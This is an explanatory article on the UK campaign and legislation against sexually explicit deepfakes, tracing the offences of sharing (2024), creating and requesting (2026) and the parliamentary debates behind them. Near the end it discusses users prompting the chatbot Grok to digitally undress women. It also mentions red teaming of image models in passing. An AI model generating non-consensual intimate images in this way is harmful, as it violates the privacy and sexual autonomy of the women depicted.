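# MyImageMyChoice and the law on sexually explicit deepfakes in the UK: from sharing to creation

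## The campaign and the law on sharing deepfakes, 2020 to January 2024

#MyImageMyChoice is a campaign by survivors and film-makers against intimate image abuse, which means taking, making or sharing intimate images of a person without consent, or threatening to share them. It began in 2020 with a call to reform the criminal law of England and Wales. At that time the law there punished some people who shared real sexual photographs of others, but its main offence left out sexually explicit deepfakes: realistic fake images or videos, usually the work of AI software, that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. Parliament has since closed that gap in two stages. Sharing a sexually explicit deepfake without consent has been an offence since 31 January 2024, and making one since 6 February 2026.

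Those dates apply only to England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland are separate jurisdictions with their own criminal offences, and an Act of the Westminster Parliament, or a provision within it, may apply in only some parts of the United Kingdom. For example, some of *Part 1 Sexual Offences*, the part of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 that now contains the ban on sharing deepfakes, extends to Northern Ireland, but the ban itself does not.

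### The film and the petition

The campaign developed alongside a documentary, *Another Body* (2023). Reuben Hamlyn, one of its two directors, had written a student paper on 4chan, an anonymous image board, and later read about the first deepfake software. In King's College London's *We want this film to influence policy*, Hamlyn recalls calling a friend, Sophie Compton, who had worked on a play about image-based sexual violence. The two spent a long time on 4chan's deepfake boards, learning how the users operated. On another site they found deepfakes of an American college student, whom the film calls "Taylor", and wrote to tell her. She replied the next day and became the film's subject. *Another Body* won a special jury award at the South by Southwest festival.

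According to Kent (2024) in *We Need A Digital #MeToo*, Compton came across the 4chan forums in 2020 and created #MyImageMyChoice to press for change through survivors' testimony, using AI to disguise their identities.

The two survivors who put their names to its British petition had a different experience from Taylor's, because the images of them were real. Ellesha's ex-partner had uploaded intimate videos of her to Pornhub. Ruby and 30 women from her hometown found their private images on a forum on a single day in June. Each of them went to the police, who responded, in Ruby's words, with "victim-blaming, apathy and incompetence". Their petition on Change.org, My Image My Choice's *#MyImageMyChoice! Change laws on sharing private images without consent*, drew 45,683 signatures. It made five demands, taken from *Shattering Lives and Myths*, a report by the law professor Clare McGlynn and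 colleagues:

1. recognise this abuse as a sexual offence;
2. give every complainant automatic anonymity;
3. cover all forms of the abuse, including threats and fake images;
4. remove motive requirements, that is, rules that make the prosecution prove why the offender did it;
5. extend civil legal aid, the public funding for legal advice outside criminal cases, to victims.

### The 2015 offence

The petition's main target was section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, the "revenge porn" offence, in force from 13 April 2015. The prosecution had to prove that the defendant disclosed a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person in it, and intended to cause that person distress. Under subsection (8), a court could not find that intent merely because distress was a natural and probable result of the disclosure. The maximum sentence was two years.

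In Ellesha's case, her ex-partner had put the videos online without her agreement. She reported him and learned that he had a long record of offences against women. The police then dropped the case, telling her that she could not prove he meant to cause her distress. Strictly, the prosecution had to prove this, but it was still hard to prove. A man who uploads such a video may want to hurt his former partner, or he may want money, attention or a laugh, and unless he has told someone his motive, the upload doesn't show which. Under subsection (8), it was not enough to show that anyone would have known how she would feel.

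The account of what the police said is Ellesha's own, but independent sources agree with her about the law. Walker's *'It was horrendous'*, an August 2022 ITV News report on her case, described the same obstacle. So did the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales. *Intimate Image Abuse*, the summary of its 2022 report, says that even a suspect who admitted sharing an image without consent would escape prosecution if nobody could prove the required purpose.

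Convictions were also rare. The Law Commission cited at least 28,201 police reports of the offence between April 2015 and December 2021, while the Ministry of Justice told Walker of "nearly 1,000" convictions by August 2022. That is fewer than four convictions per hundred reports. The two figures cover slightly different periods, and they do not distinguish cases that failed because of the motive requirement from those that failed for other reasons, such as a victim withdrawing.

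Deepfakes were excluded at an earlier step, by the definition of the image. The official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* indicate how the definition applied to each common type. An image generated entirely by computer was outside the offence because it contained no photographed element, however real it looked. A "nudified" picture, in which software strips the clothes from an ordinary photograph, did contain a photographed element, but section 35 excluded any image that was sexual only because someone had altered it. A face-swap, which puts the victim's face on a performer's body in a real pornographic film, was excluded because the victim appeared in the sexual scene only through the merging of two images. These exclusions applied whatever the sharer's motive, so someone could send a deepfake to a woman's whole family with the declared aim of humiliating her and still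 not commit this offence.

The petition's claim that "no laws" covered deepfakes was slightly overstated. The Law Commission noted that police sometimes used harassment, blackmail or communications offences where the facts allowed, but none of these offences was written to deal with deepfakes.

Section 33 also did not give complainants automatic anonymity, and the campaign joined an earlier effort to change this. In an article for Durham University (2023), McGlynn names Keeley Richards-Shaw as the first of many survivors to speak out and demand a change in the law. McGlynn's survey at that time found that 75% of the public favoured automatic anonymity. One victim later told McGlynn and colleagues that without it she would never report the crime to the police.

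### The Law Commission's review

When the campaign started, the Law Commission was already reviewing the law on taking, making and sharing intimate images, which the Ministry of Justice had asked it to do in 2019. The terms of reference, included in the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, mention both section 33 and new technology for producing realistic sexual images. The consultation ran from 26 February to 27 May 2021, and its proposals included an offence of sharing deepfakes, according to the Law Commission's *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims*. The Commission received 354 written responses, and more than 300 respondents supported an offence that would apply regardless of motive.

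On 29 June 2021, before the review ended, an amendment extended section 33 to threats to disclose a private sexual image, though the prosecution still had to prove an intention to cause distress.

The final report, published on 7 July 2022, recommended a base offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the reason, with a maximum of six months in prison. More serious offences, with a maximum of two or three years, would cover people who acted to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim, who sought sexual gratification, or who threatened to share an image. The Commission accepted that a victim's suffering does not depend on the offender's motive, but argued that some motives make the offender more blameworthy, and compared this to the distinction between murder and manslaughter. For sharing and threats, it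 would no longer matter whether the image was original, altered or wholly invented, so long as it appeared to be an intimate image of the victim. All complainants would have anonymity for life. The Commission advised against making it a crime simply to create such an image, and the campaign took up that issue next.

Women's groups were pleased with the central point. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2022) had long argued that consent should be the only relevant factor, because evidence of motive is hard to get.

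It is hard to establish how much the campaign contributed to this. In *#MYIMAGEMYCHOICE Campaign*, a page on the film producer Elizabeth Woodward's website, My Image My Choice claims that survivors' testimonies contributed to the review, and lists Bell Ribeiro-Addy, Jess Phillips and Maria Miller among its supporters in Parliament. The claim about testimony is plausible, because the consultation was open to the public and the petition urged its readers to respond. But it is the campaign's own claim, and testimony could have contributed to the review without changing its outcome. Ministers had commissioned the review, with fake images already in its remit, before the campaign existed, and the petition's demands came from academics who had been making them for some time. McGlynn also responded to the consultation directly. In *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image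 Abuse*, McGlynn and Rackley (2021) argued for automatic anonymity and against any need to prove specific harm. The Law Commission does credit a "successful public campaign" for the 2021 change on threats, but its footnote cites a report by Refuge, the domestic abuse charity.

Outside reporting does confirm that the campaign had a public role. Before the government had responded, Walker's report for ITV used Ellesha's story to explain the motive requirement to a national audience and quoted Compton's warning that the proposals "may or may not be implemented". #MyImageMyChoice most likely added pressure and human detail to a reform that was already under way.

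### The sharing offence

The government accepted the recommendations on 25 November 2022 and put those on sharing into the Online Safety Bill, which became law in October 2023. Section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* added section 66B, the sharing offence, to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offence took effect on 31 January 2024, and sections 33 to 35 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* stopped applying to new conduct on the same day.

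Section 66B contains four offences. The first is consent-based, requiring that the person depicted did not consent and that the sharer did not reasonably believe they did. Each of the others either adds a motive or concerns threats.

| Subsection | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Basic offence | Intentional sharing; no consent; no reasonable belief in consent | Six months |
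| (2) Intent to harm | Intentional sharing; no consent; intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | Two years |
| (3) Sexual gratification | Intentional sharing; no consent; no reasonable belief in consent; purpose of sexual gratification for the sharer or someone else | Two years |
| (4) Threat to share | A threat; intention that the victim, or someone who knows the victim, will fear it, or recklessness about that | Two years |

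A court can impose a fine, a prison sentence or both. Only a magistrates' court, which sits without a jury, can try the basic offence. The maximum prison sentence for that offence is six months, which would rise to 51 weeks if a long-delayed provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 came into force.

Under subsection (1), the sharer's reason does not affect guilt unless it amounts to a reasonable excuse, which the defendant must prove. Whether a belief in consent was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the sharer took to find out. "Sharing" means giving or showing the image to another person, or making it available to them, by any means. The internet service that carries the image does not count as a sharer.

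If a court acquits someone of sharing with intent to harm, or for sexual gratification, it can still convict them of the basic offence. In a case like Ellesha's, a prosecutor could now win a conviction for the upload even after failing to prove that the ex-partner intended distress. To convict someone of threatening to share an image, the prosecution need not prove that the image exists.

Two phrases in the *Online Safety Act 2023* bring deepfakes within the sharing offence. The image need only "appear to show" the victim, and "photograph" and "film" include any image that looks like a photograph or film, "whether made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way". Section 66D, which defines the terms, takes this meaning from the section before the sharing offence. The test now depends on what a picture looks like, whereas the 2015 test depended on where it came from. The offence therefore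 covers face-swaps, nudified photographs and wholly synthetic images, but not drawings or cartoons that do not look like photographs.

Section 66D also defines an "intimate state". A person is in one if the image shows, or appears to show, any of the following:

- the person taking part in a sexual act, or doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual;
- all or part of the person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts;
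- the person urinating or defecating, or carrying out the personal care that goes with it.

"Exposed" includes body parts covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing. It also includes parts hidden by an object or digital edit, if the hidden area is no bigger than underwear would cover. O'Connell's *New protections for private and intimate images and videos* gives the example of a nude that the sharer has censored with emojis or black bars. The law does not cover images of a kind ordinarily seen in public, such as beach photographs, but it protects images of breastfeeding wherever it happens.

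Section 66C then lists four exemptions. Two cover family pictures of children and images shared for a child's medical care. Another covers voluntary nudity in a public place where the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as a streaker at a match. The last covers images that have already been public with the person's consent. On its wording, this exemption applies to the intimate image itself, so it does not cover a nudified version of holiday photographs that a woman has posted. The Law Commission wanted the exemption to lapse once the person withdrew consent and the sharer knew it, but the Act has no such limit.

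These changes were not retrospective. The Revenge Porn Helpline's *Intimate image abuse laws in the UK* explains that the applicable law depends on the date of the incident, and that anything before 31 January 2024 still falls under the 2015 Act, which has a motive requirement and excludes altered images.

### The five demands in January 2024

The Act met the demand for anonymity more completely than any other. Anonymity is available to victims of all four offences, according to O'Connell, a law lecturer at Royal Holloway and a partner of the campaign.

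The campaign won the principle that sharing can be an offence whatever the motive, and prosecutors do not have to prove a purpose to get a conviction for the basic offence. Motive still determines whether an offender faces a maximum sentence of six months or two years. SWGfL, an online safety charity, objected that survivors had only six months to report the basic offence, when many do not discover the abuse in that time. Voyeurism, the offence of secretly recording someone, kept its motive requirement. The Act's new offence of sending unsolicited pictures of genitals also depends on motive, although the End Violence Against Women Coalition had asked for a consent-based version.

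The demand for recognition as a sexual offence was partly met. The sharing offence is in the Sexual Offences Act, which O'Connell described as going "some way towards" that goal. But O'Connell says the sex offenders' register applies to the more serious forms, specifically sharing for sexual gratification, so a person convicted of the basic offence would not go on it.

Legal aid is the clearest failure, because the sharing provisions are entirely criminal law and do not fund advice for victims. SWGfL has since said that most survivors must choose between paying for legal action and accepting continued harm.

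The Act did not meet the demand to cover every form of the abuse. It dealt with threats and with the sharing of fakes, but not with taking images, so photographing down a woman's top was still no offence in itself, although sharing the result was. *Changing the Law*, a paper in *The Journal of Criminal Law*, called the new framework "improved but not comprehensive" and predicted that it would complicate matters for women facing this abuse from partners. The Act also did not make it an offence to create a sexually explicit deepfake and keep it. A year after the sharing offence was passed, a minister confirmed that it was a crime to share one without consent "but not an offence to make one" (Hansard, 2025).

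## The campaign for a creation offence, February 2024 to June 2025

From 31 January 2024 it was an offence in England and Wales to share a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, but not to make one and keep it. Lawyers had debated since 2022 whether the law should treat the two differently.

### Whether making an image should be a crime

Some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation said that making sexually explicit deepfakes might be common and could cause the same kinds of harm as other intimate image abuse. The Commission still advised against a creation offence in 2022. On the evidence it had heard, most of the harm came when someone shared the image or threatened to share it.

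*Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) sets out the rest of the Commission's reasoning. The Commission agreed that making a deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy. But it thought that a person who does not know about the image suffers little or no harm, so a ban on making one would restrict the maker's freedom of expression more than the harm justified. It said that secretly taking a real photograph is different because it invades privacy more tangibly and violates autonomy whether or not the victim finds out.

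Allen mainly objects that the Commission contradicted itself, because it had refused to make proof of harm part of any of its offences. This objection is weaker than it looks. The Commission left out proof of harm largely because harm is hard to prove and the requirement would block prosecutions. Parliament can ban a kind of conduct because it usually does harm, without requiring proof in each case. The distinction between taking and making is harder to defend. Unlike a fake, a real photograph reveals something true about a woman's body, so the two acts differ in how they affect privacy. But the Commission accepted that both violate autonomy, and there is no obvious difference between them in that respect.

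McGlynn, whose work had supplied the campaign's original demands, replied on the question of harm in a briefing for peers. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, read part of it to the House of Lords in January 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)*, 2025). McGlynn argued that the creator takes control of how a person "appears, talks, and acts" sexually, and that victims experience this as a sexual assault. She also argued that the image's existence is a threat, since its owner can share it instantly and a hacker can steal it. Because anyone can now make such an image, she added, even women who have not been targeted live under that threat.

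Parts of this argument do not answer the Commission's point, because a woman cannot experience an image as an assault, or fear what its owner will do with it, unless she knows that it exists. But the image could leak whether or not she knows about it, and the wider fear of being targeted does not depend on any particular image. There was also a precedent in upskirting cases. Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister who handled the issue in the Lords, told the same debate that courts had convicted people even when the woman never learned of the offence.

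The technology had also spread in the meantime. The Commission's summary mentioned one "nudifying" website that had 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. By 2023, anyone with one clear picture of a face could make a 60-second pornographic deepfake in under 25 minutes for free, according to a study by the company Security Hero that PoliticsHome cites. When more people have more of these images, more will leak, but there will also be more cases than the police can investigate. On enforcement, Allen argued that an offence would at least give victims the option of going to the police, and would set a standard.

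### Jodie's case

Much of the argument in Parliament came back to a survivor known as Jodie. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, told her story in Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). Over five years, a man Jodie considered her best friend took pictures from her private Instagram page, in which she was fully clothed, and posted them on internet forums. Degrading captions invited strangers to say what they would like to do to "little Jodie" and to put her into pornographic scenes. One of the resulting images showed her as a schoolgirl being raped by a teacher.

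He was convicted only of sending offensive messages. The Metropolitan Police defended the outcome to PoliticsHome, saying that officers had found an offence and prosecuted it successfully despite legal advice that it would be exceptionally hard to prove. The force added that most of the victims attended the hearing and could present statements. Jodie replied that only four of the 14 victims read one out.

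On Owen's account, the friend had asked other people to make the images, so a ban on creation alone might have missed him, although people often cite the case as an argument for such a ban. Even if the sharing offence had been in force, it would not have covered the pictures he posted, because they were not intimate. Jodie's supporters therefore wanted an offence of requesting a deepfake as well as one of making it.

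### The proposal of April 2024

The Conservative government first proposed a creation offence on 16 April 2024, when Laura Farris, the minister for victims and safeguarding, announced an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill. The amendment would make it an offence to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the creator never meant to share it. A week earlier, McGlynn had argued for a creation offence in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

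The offence as announced required intent to cause the victim alarm, humiliation or distress. The only penalty was an unlimited fine.

Campaigners had long objected to motive requirements, which suit a creation offence particularly badly. Someone who makes a fake and hides it can plausibly say that he never meant the woman depicted to see it and so cannot have meant to distress her, whereas someone who uploads a video of a former partner has done something she is likely to discover. The announcement promised to cover people with no intention of sharing, but many of them could have argued that they meant no distress.

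Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called a general election on 22 May 2024, before the bill had passed. The bill and its proposed creation offence lapsed with that Parliament. Labour won the election with a manifesto promise to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

### The alliance

By this time #MyImageMyChoice was one of several groups working on the issue. The women's magazine Glamour had held a roundtable in Parliament at the start of a campaign about consent, where survivors described what the abuse had done to them. Glamour, the End Violence Against Women Coalition, McGlynn and #NotYourPorn, which campaigns against image-based abuse, then made a joint demand and launched a petition. Deborah Joseph, Glamour's European editorial director, called for "a complete overhaul" of the system, with a dedicated Image-Based Abuse law, in the coalition's *New campaign survivors demand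 law to stop image based abuse*.

The campaigners wanted much more than a creation offence. McGlynn proposed making it criminal to create, solicit, take, share or threaten to share intimate images without consent. Victims would also be able to claim compensation in the civil courts and obtain orders making perpetrators and internet platforms delete or remove the material quickly. McGlynn and Rackley (2021) had already asked the Law Commission for similar powers to order deletion in both the civil and the criminal courts.

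Owen became the alliance's parliamentary sponsor. In the Parallel Parliament record of the bill's second reading, Owen named #MyImageMyChoice among its backers, along with the End Violence Against Women Coalition, #NotYourPorn, Jodie's campaign, the Revenge Porn Helpline and Refuge, and thanked McGlynn for advice. Owen credited Jodie with inspiring the bill's ban on requests, #NotYourPorn with spotting a problem with time limits, and the Revenge Porn Helpline with the case behind the rules on deletion.

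Owen used research from #MyImageMyChoice on the scale of the abuse, which showed that one new app had processed 600,000 images in its first three weeks. In February 2025 she also thanked "Sophie from My Image, My Choice" as one of the campaigners who had been with her "every step of the way". This is better evidence of the campaign's influence than exists for the Law Commission's review, because the legislator herself gave the credit. However, she credited #MyImageMyChoice as part of a group and did not attribute any particular clause of the bill to it.

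### Owen's bill

Owen introduced the Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill on 6 September 2024. It was a private member's bill, meaning it came from an individual peer and had no guarantee of government time or support. The text in House of Lords' *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* (2024) applied only to England and Wales and would have taken effect on the day it passed.

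The bill would have made it an offence to take an intimate image of a person, or to create or solicit a fake one, without the person's consent, and would have let courts order deletion. Its definition of taking included screenshots. It also widened the definition of an intimate image to cover pictures of a clothed woman with semen on them, whether real or added by AI. At the time, a victim of this had to rely on harassment or communications offences.

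At the second reading on 13 December 2024, Ponsonby said he found it difficult to disagree with any of the speeches, but declined to support the bill. He said the government would keep its manifesto promise through its own legislation later in the session, because new offences had to fit with existing law. Owen asked whether the government's offence would be consent-based. Ponsonby replied that victims never have to prove an offender's intent, since that is the job of the police and prosecutors. His reply was correct but did not answer the question, because prosecutors who cannot prove a required motive lose the case. In the Revenge Porn Helpline's *If Not Now, When?* (2024), a staff member who watched from the gallery described "disbelief and anger".

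Within days Owen had put the main proposals forward again as an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill already in the Lords. The best vehicle, she told peers, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, was "the one that gets there quickest". Browne, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbencher Baroness Kidron added their names. A government bill was much more likely to become law than her own, and ministers now had to defeat the amendment or negotiate. Owen's own bill passed the Lords on 7 February 2025, but by then the main negotiations were about the Data Bill.

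### Consent or motive

The government's first draft for the Data Bill, Amendment 56A, was much like the lapsed proposal. It required the prosecution to prove either an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification, and the only penalty was again a fine. It also covered fewer images than the sharing offence. It did not cover a fake showing someone in underwear, for instance, unless the scene was sexual.

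On 28 January 2025 Ponsonby moved this amendment so that the House could debate it, but announced that the government no longer wanted it. Ministers had considered more evidence and now agreed that lack of consent should be enough. They would also adopt the sharing offence's definition of an intimate image. Lord Pannick, a crossbench peer and barrister, warned that if a motive requirement were kept, defendants would offer "all sorts of spurious explanations", including that they had not acted for sexual gratification.

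Ponsonby acknowledged a worry that a broad offence might bring too many children before the courts. His answer was to work with the Department for Education on misogyny, and the offence stayed broad. *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law* (McGlynn, 2025) attributes the change to strong pressure, expert advocacy and the Lords debate that Owen led. The sequence of events supports this, because the government had a motive-based draft ready and dropped it during the negotiations.

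### Requests

Ministers first said that no new offence was needed for requesting a sexually explicit deepfake. The Serious Crime Act 2007 already makes it a crime to encourage or assist almost any other crime, so once creating these images was illegal, asking someone in the country to create one would be illegal too.

Jodie's case shows why this was not enough. A person posting on an anonymous forum does not know who will respond or from where, and whoever makes the image may live in a country where doing so is legal. Ponsonby accepted the aim but warned that special offences of encouragement were rare, and that a badly drafted one could have unintended effects elsewhere in the criminal law.

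Browne thought that ministers had misunderstood the proposed offence, which would be the request itself. Similarly, a drug importer in Britain who telephones a supplier in Colombia and orders six kilograms of cocaine commits a crime in Britain, and nobody has to extend British law to Colombia. Pannick agreed that international law posed no difficulty.

By the third reading, on 5 February 2025, both sides agreed on the substance and disagreed only on timing. The government wanted to add the offence later, in the Commons. Owen had first raised the matter the previous July and wanted it in the bill before it left the Lords. The Northern Times reported that the government gave way that day, with Ponsonby citing the "strength of feeling" in the chamber. MPs later replaced Owen's wording with a separate requesting offence, which applies wherever the person receiving the request is and whether or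 not anyone makes the image.

### Time limits, prison and deletion

Like the basic sharing offence, the new offence could be tried only in magistrates' courts, so a prosecution would normally have to begin within six months of the crime. SWGfL had already objected to this short limit. Owen proposed that the six months run from the day the victim found out. Ponsonby pointed out that some victims never find out, and that the police may discover the images first.

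Under the final rule, as Ponsonby described it in the May debate recorded in Parallel Parliament, a prosecution must begin within six months of a prosecutor having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. Counting the six months from when there is enough evidence helps in cases where the victim does not know about the image. But a woman who discovers an image four years after someone made it is too late under this rule, whereas Owen's version, which had no three-year limit, would have given her time to act.

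The government insisted for longer that a fine should be the only penalty. Ponsonby argued that serious cases would usually involve other offences that courts could already punish with prison, such as threatening to share the image. Owen replied that a man who lets his partner know he has made deepfakes of her does not need to voice a threat. Ponsonby thought this might count as a threat, but conceded that the courts would have to test it. This was a weak basis for ruling out prison, because the threat offence requires an actual threat to share.

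Owen also pointed out that the government planned to allow prison for taking an intimate image without consent. She cited research by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, which found that teenagers thought sexually explicit deepfakes were worse than abuse involving real images. Their reasons included the victim's lack of control over how she appears and the anonymity of the person responsible. Two survivors, Jodie and Sophie, called a fine insulting, and Sophie said it would not have deterred the man who targeted her. Owen put the question to the House. The Act as passed allows magistrates to impose a prison sentence, a fine or both.

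The campaigners got less than they had asked for on deletion. The Revenge Porn Helpline had told Owen about a woman whose former boyfriend faced charges for sharing her intimate images. After a long fight for justice, the police told her they had to return his devices with the images still on them. Ministers at first said the law already dealt with this, because courts can make deprivation orders, which take away property used to commit a crime. But courts seldom made these orders. Owen cited a Refuge finding that only 3% of convictions for image-based abuse led to the offender losing the images.

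There was also a technical difficulty, because a deepfake is the product of the crime and not obviously something used to commit it. The government agreed to amend the sentencing law to make clear that courts could take both the images and the hardware holding them, though courts would have no duty to do so. The government rejected Owen's request for a code of practice on how courts should use these orders, on the constitutional ground that ministers should not instruct judges. When Owen asked whether the power would reach copies in cloud storage, Ponsonby said this was "certainly the intention" but the matter was "extremely complex".

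### The "reasonable excuse" defence

The longest dispute was over the government's proposed defence of reasonable excuse. A defendant who had made an image without consent, and without any reasonable belief in consent, could escape conviction by proving such an excuse. Pannick said in January that he could not think of one. The Lords removed the defence in February, and the Commons put it back.

Ministers said that without it the offence would breach Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Their examples were satirical pictures of a person on the toilet or in boxer shorts. This problem resulted partly from the campaigners' earlier success. The government's first draft had not covered such pictures, but the wider definition borrowed from the sharing offence did. Ministers also mentioned covert police work and "red teaming", in which a technology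 company tries to make its own AI model produce forbidden images to find its weaknesses.

Owen answered that companies could run these tests on images of people who had consented. Pannick advised her that courts must already interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention where possible, so a genuine satirist would be protected without a general defence. Ponsonby said that a defendant who called an image art or satire would need evidence, and the court would decide. Owen had less confidence in the system, citing Refuge's finding that only 4% of offenders in recorded cases of image-based abuse were charged.

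On 12 May 2025 the two sides agreed that the defence would stay for both creating and requesting, and the government accepted a legal duty to review how the defence works and publish the results within two years of the offences taking effect. Owen remained worried that Parliament might take a long time to correct the law if the review found abusers escaping justice. The government confirmed its support for the review in the Commons on 14 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*.

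An unrelated argument about AI and copyright held up the bill for another month. The Lords gave their final agreement on 11 June (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Lords adopted Data (Use and Access) Bill*, 2025), and the bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. The new offences could not take effect until ministers set a date, whereas Owen's private member's bill would have come into force on the day it passed.

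## What the creation offence covers and how it came into force

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the creation offence (section 66E) and the requesting offence (section 66F) to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Both are part of the law of England and Wales only, and they cover only acts committed on or after 6 February 2026.

### Creating an image

For a conviction under section 66E, the prosecution must prove five things:

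1. the defendant intentionally created an image of another person;
2. it is a "purported intimate image", which means that it looks like a photograph or film of that person in an intimate state, or seems to include one, but is at least partly fake;
3. the person in it looks like an adult;
4. that person did not consent to its creation;
5. the defendant did not reasonably believe that they consented.

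Nothing on this list concerns the defendant's motive, or what the defendant did with the image afterwards.

The definition excludes unaltered photographs, even those taken secretly. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a new offence of taking intimate photographs without consent, but that part of the Act was not yet in force in July 2026.

The age test depends on how old the person looks in the image. If some features suggest a child and others an adult, the test uses the predominant impression. Section 66E can therefore cover a fake that makes a 16-year-old look 25, but not one that makes a 25-year-old look 12.

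A person can consent to a specific image or give general consent that covers it, and the test for a reasonable belief in consent is the same as for the sharing offence. A woman who posts holiday pictures has agreed to let people see them, but that is no reason to think she has agreed to a nude version.

Subsection (4) excludes ordinary photo editing from the offence. Altering a photograph counts as creating an image only if the result shows intimate detail or a person not shown in the original. The exclusion does not cover either of the common kinds of deepfake made from real pictures, because nudifying a photograph adds intimate detail and a face-swap adds a person.

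The Act does not define "reasonable excuse", the defence that peers argued over, so for now the best guide is the examples ministers gave in Parliament. The government must publish its review of the defence for both offences by 5 February 2028.

### Requesting an image

A person commits the requesting offence as soon as they make the request, whether or not anyone produces the image. It does not matter whether other people have asked for the same thing or which country the person asked is in. The request can be vague or detailed, and it can go to one person or to anyone who reads it. Jodie's friend would commit this offence if he posted his invitations to strangers today, even if nobody replied.

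The Act also covers people who avoid asking outright. Accepting an offer or meeting its conditions counts as a request. If a forum user offers to create a nude image of any woman whose picture he receives, sending him a picture counts as a request. A second offence in the same section covers asking that an image, if somebody makes one, include or leave out something in particular. This could apply to someone who joins another person's thread and asks only that the woman be shown with a certain tattoo.

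For this offence, the woman's consent must cover both the request itself and the audience it is made to. If she lets her partner ask one friend for such a picture, she has not consented to the same request being posted on a public forum.

### Punishment, time limits and devices

Both offences carry the same penalties as the basic sharing offence, with a maximum of six months in prison. Section 138 has no equivalent of the more serious sharing offences, which carry up to two years. It also did not add either offence to the list of crimes that can put an offender on the sex offenders' register.

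The six-month time limit runs from when the prosecutor has enough evidence. The prosecutor's signed certificate is conclusive about that date, so a defendant has little scope to argue that the time limit has expired. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would apply the same rule to the basic sharing offence, but that provision was also not in force in July 2026. Without it, a prosecutor could still charge someone with making an image after the deadline for charging them with the basic offence of sharing it had passed.

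The explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* gives phones, laptops and hard drives as examples of what a deprivation order can cover. After a conviction for requesting a fake intimate image, the order can also cover any such image of the same woman that the offender obtained by asking, even if it is not the one he asked for. Courts can make these orders without an application from the prosecution. In March 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service updated its guidance so that prosecutors would consider deprivation orders early in a case.

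### Applying the offences to particular cases

Prosecutors have little official help with difficult cases. The CPS's *Rape and Sexual Offences* guidance covers the two offences in one paragraph, which restates the definition. Magistrates' decisions do not bind other courts, so doubts about the wording will last until a case reaches a higher court on appeal.

| What the person does | Result under sections 66E and 66F | How certain |
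|---|---|---|
| Runs a colleague's photograph through a nudification app and keeps the result private | Creation offence | Almost certain |
| Asks on a forum for fake nudes of a woman, and nobody answers | Requesting offence | Clear |
| Draws an explicit cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph | No offence | Clear |
| Crops or brightens a real nude photograph | No offence, though sharing it without consent is one | Clear |
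| Makes a fake nude that appears to show a child | Neither offence; the law on indecent images of children applies | Clear |
| Changes a picture so that a woman appears in an ordinary bikini | Probably no offence | Awaits a court |
| Privately tells a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, and it does | Probably the creation offence | Awaits a court |

The justice minister Davies-Jones (2026) reminded MPs in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* that making an indecent image of anyone under 18 is already an offence. CPS guidance says the making must be deliberate, and the person must know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. This law goes further in some ways than the law on adults. Possessing such an image is a crime, and a separate offence covers cartoons, drawings and computer-generated images. The image also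 only has to be indecent, so a swimwear edit of a 15-year-old could be criminal even though the same edit of an adult is not.

The offence probably covers an image of a drawn body with the victim's real face pasted on it, though this is harder to classify than an ordinary cartoon. Under section 66E, the image need only seem to "include" a photograph of her, and nothing in the section requires the naked part to look photographic.

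Breasts covered only by a bra already count as "exposed", so a defendant who used an app to remove the bra could argue that the new picture showed nothing the original did not. A court would probably reject this, since the bare skin is new on any ordinary reading, but the law's wording leaves room for the argument.

The law firm Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* (2026) discusses whether the user or the company that controls the chatbot creates an image when someone prompts Grok, which is built into the social media platform X. The firm concludes that even if the user does not create the image, the user has requested it. That conclusion is open to doubt because section 66F covers requests directed or made available to a "person or persons", and a chatbot is not a person. The company is a person in law, but nobody there reads the prompt. A public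 post tagging Grok fits the section better because other people can see it.

The stronger argument is that the user creates the image. The CPS says the offence is aimed at AI-generated deepfakes, which people usually make by giving instructions to software. If that did not count as creating, section 66E would not cover most of what Parliament meant it to cover. The same reasoning applies to the nudification app in the table, where the user chooses the photograph and the app has only one purpose. It is harder to show that the company intentionally created a particular image, although supplying a nudification tool has been a separate offence since 29 June 2026.

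Fake bikini pictures are the case that matters most in practice, because so many people asked Grok for them. A bikini leaves part of the breasts or buttocks bare, but the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", and people wear bikinis at the beach. It is therefore probably lawful to make a fake of a woman in an ordinary bikini, but a crime to make one of her in underwear that shows the same amount of skin.

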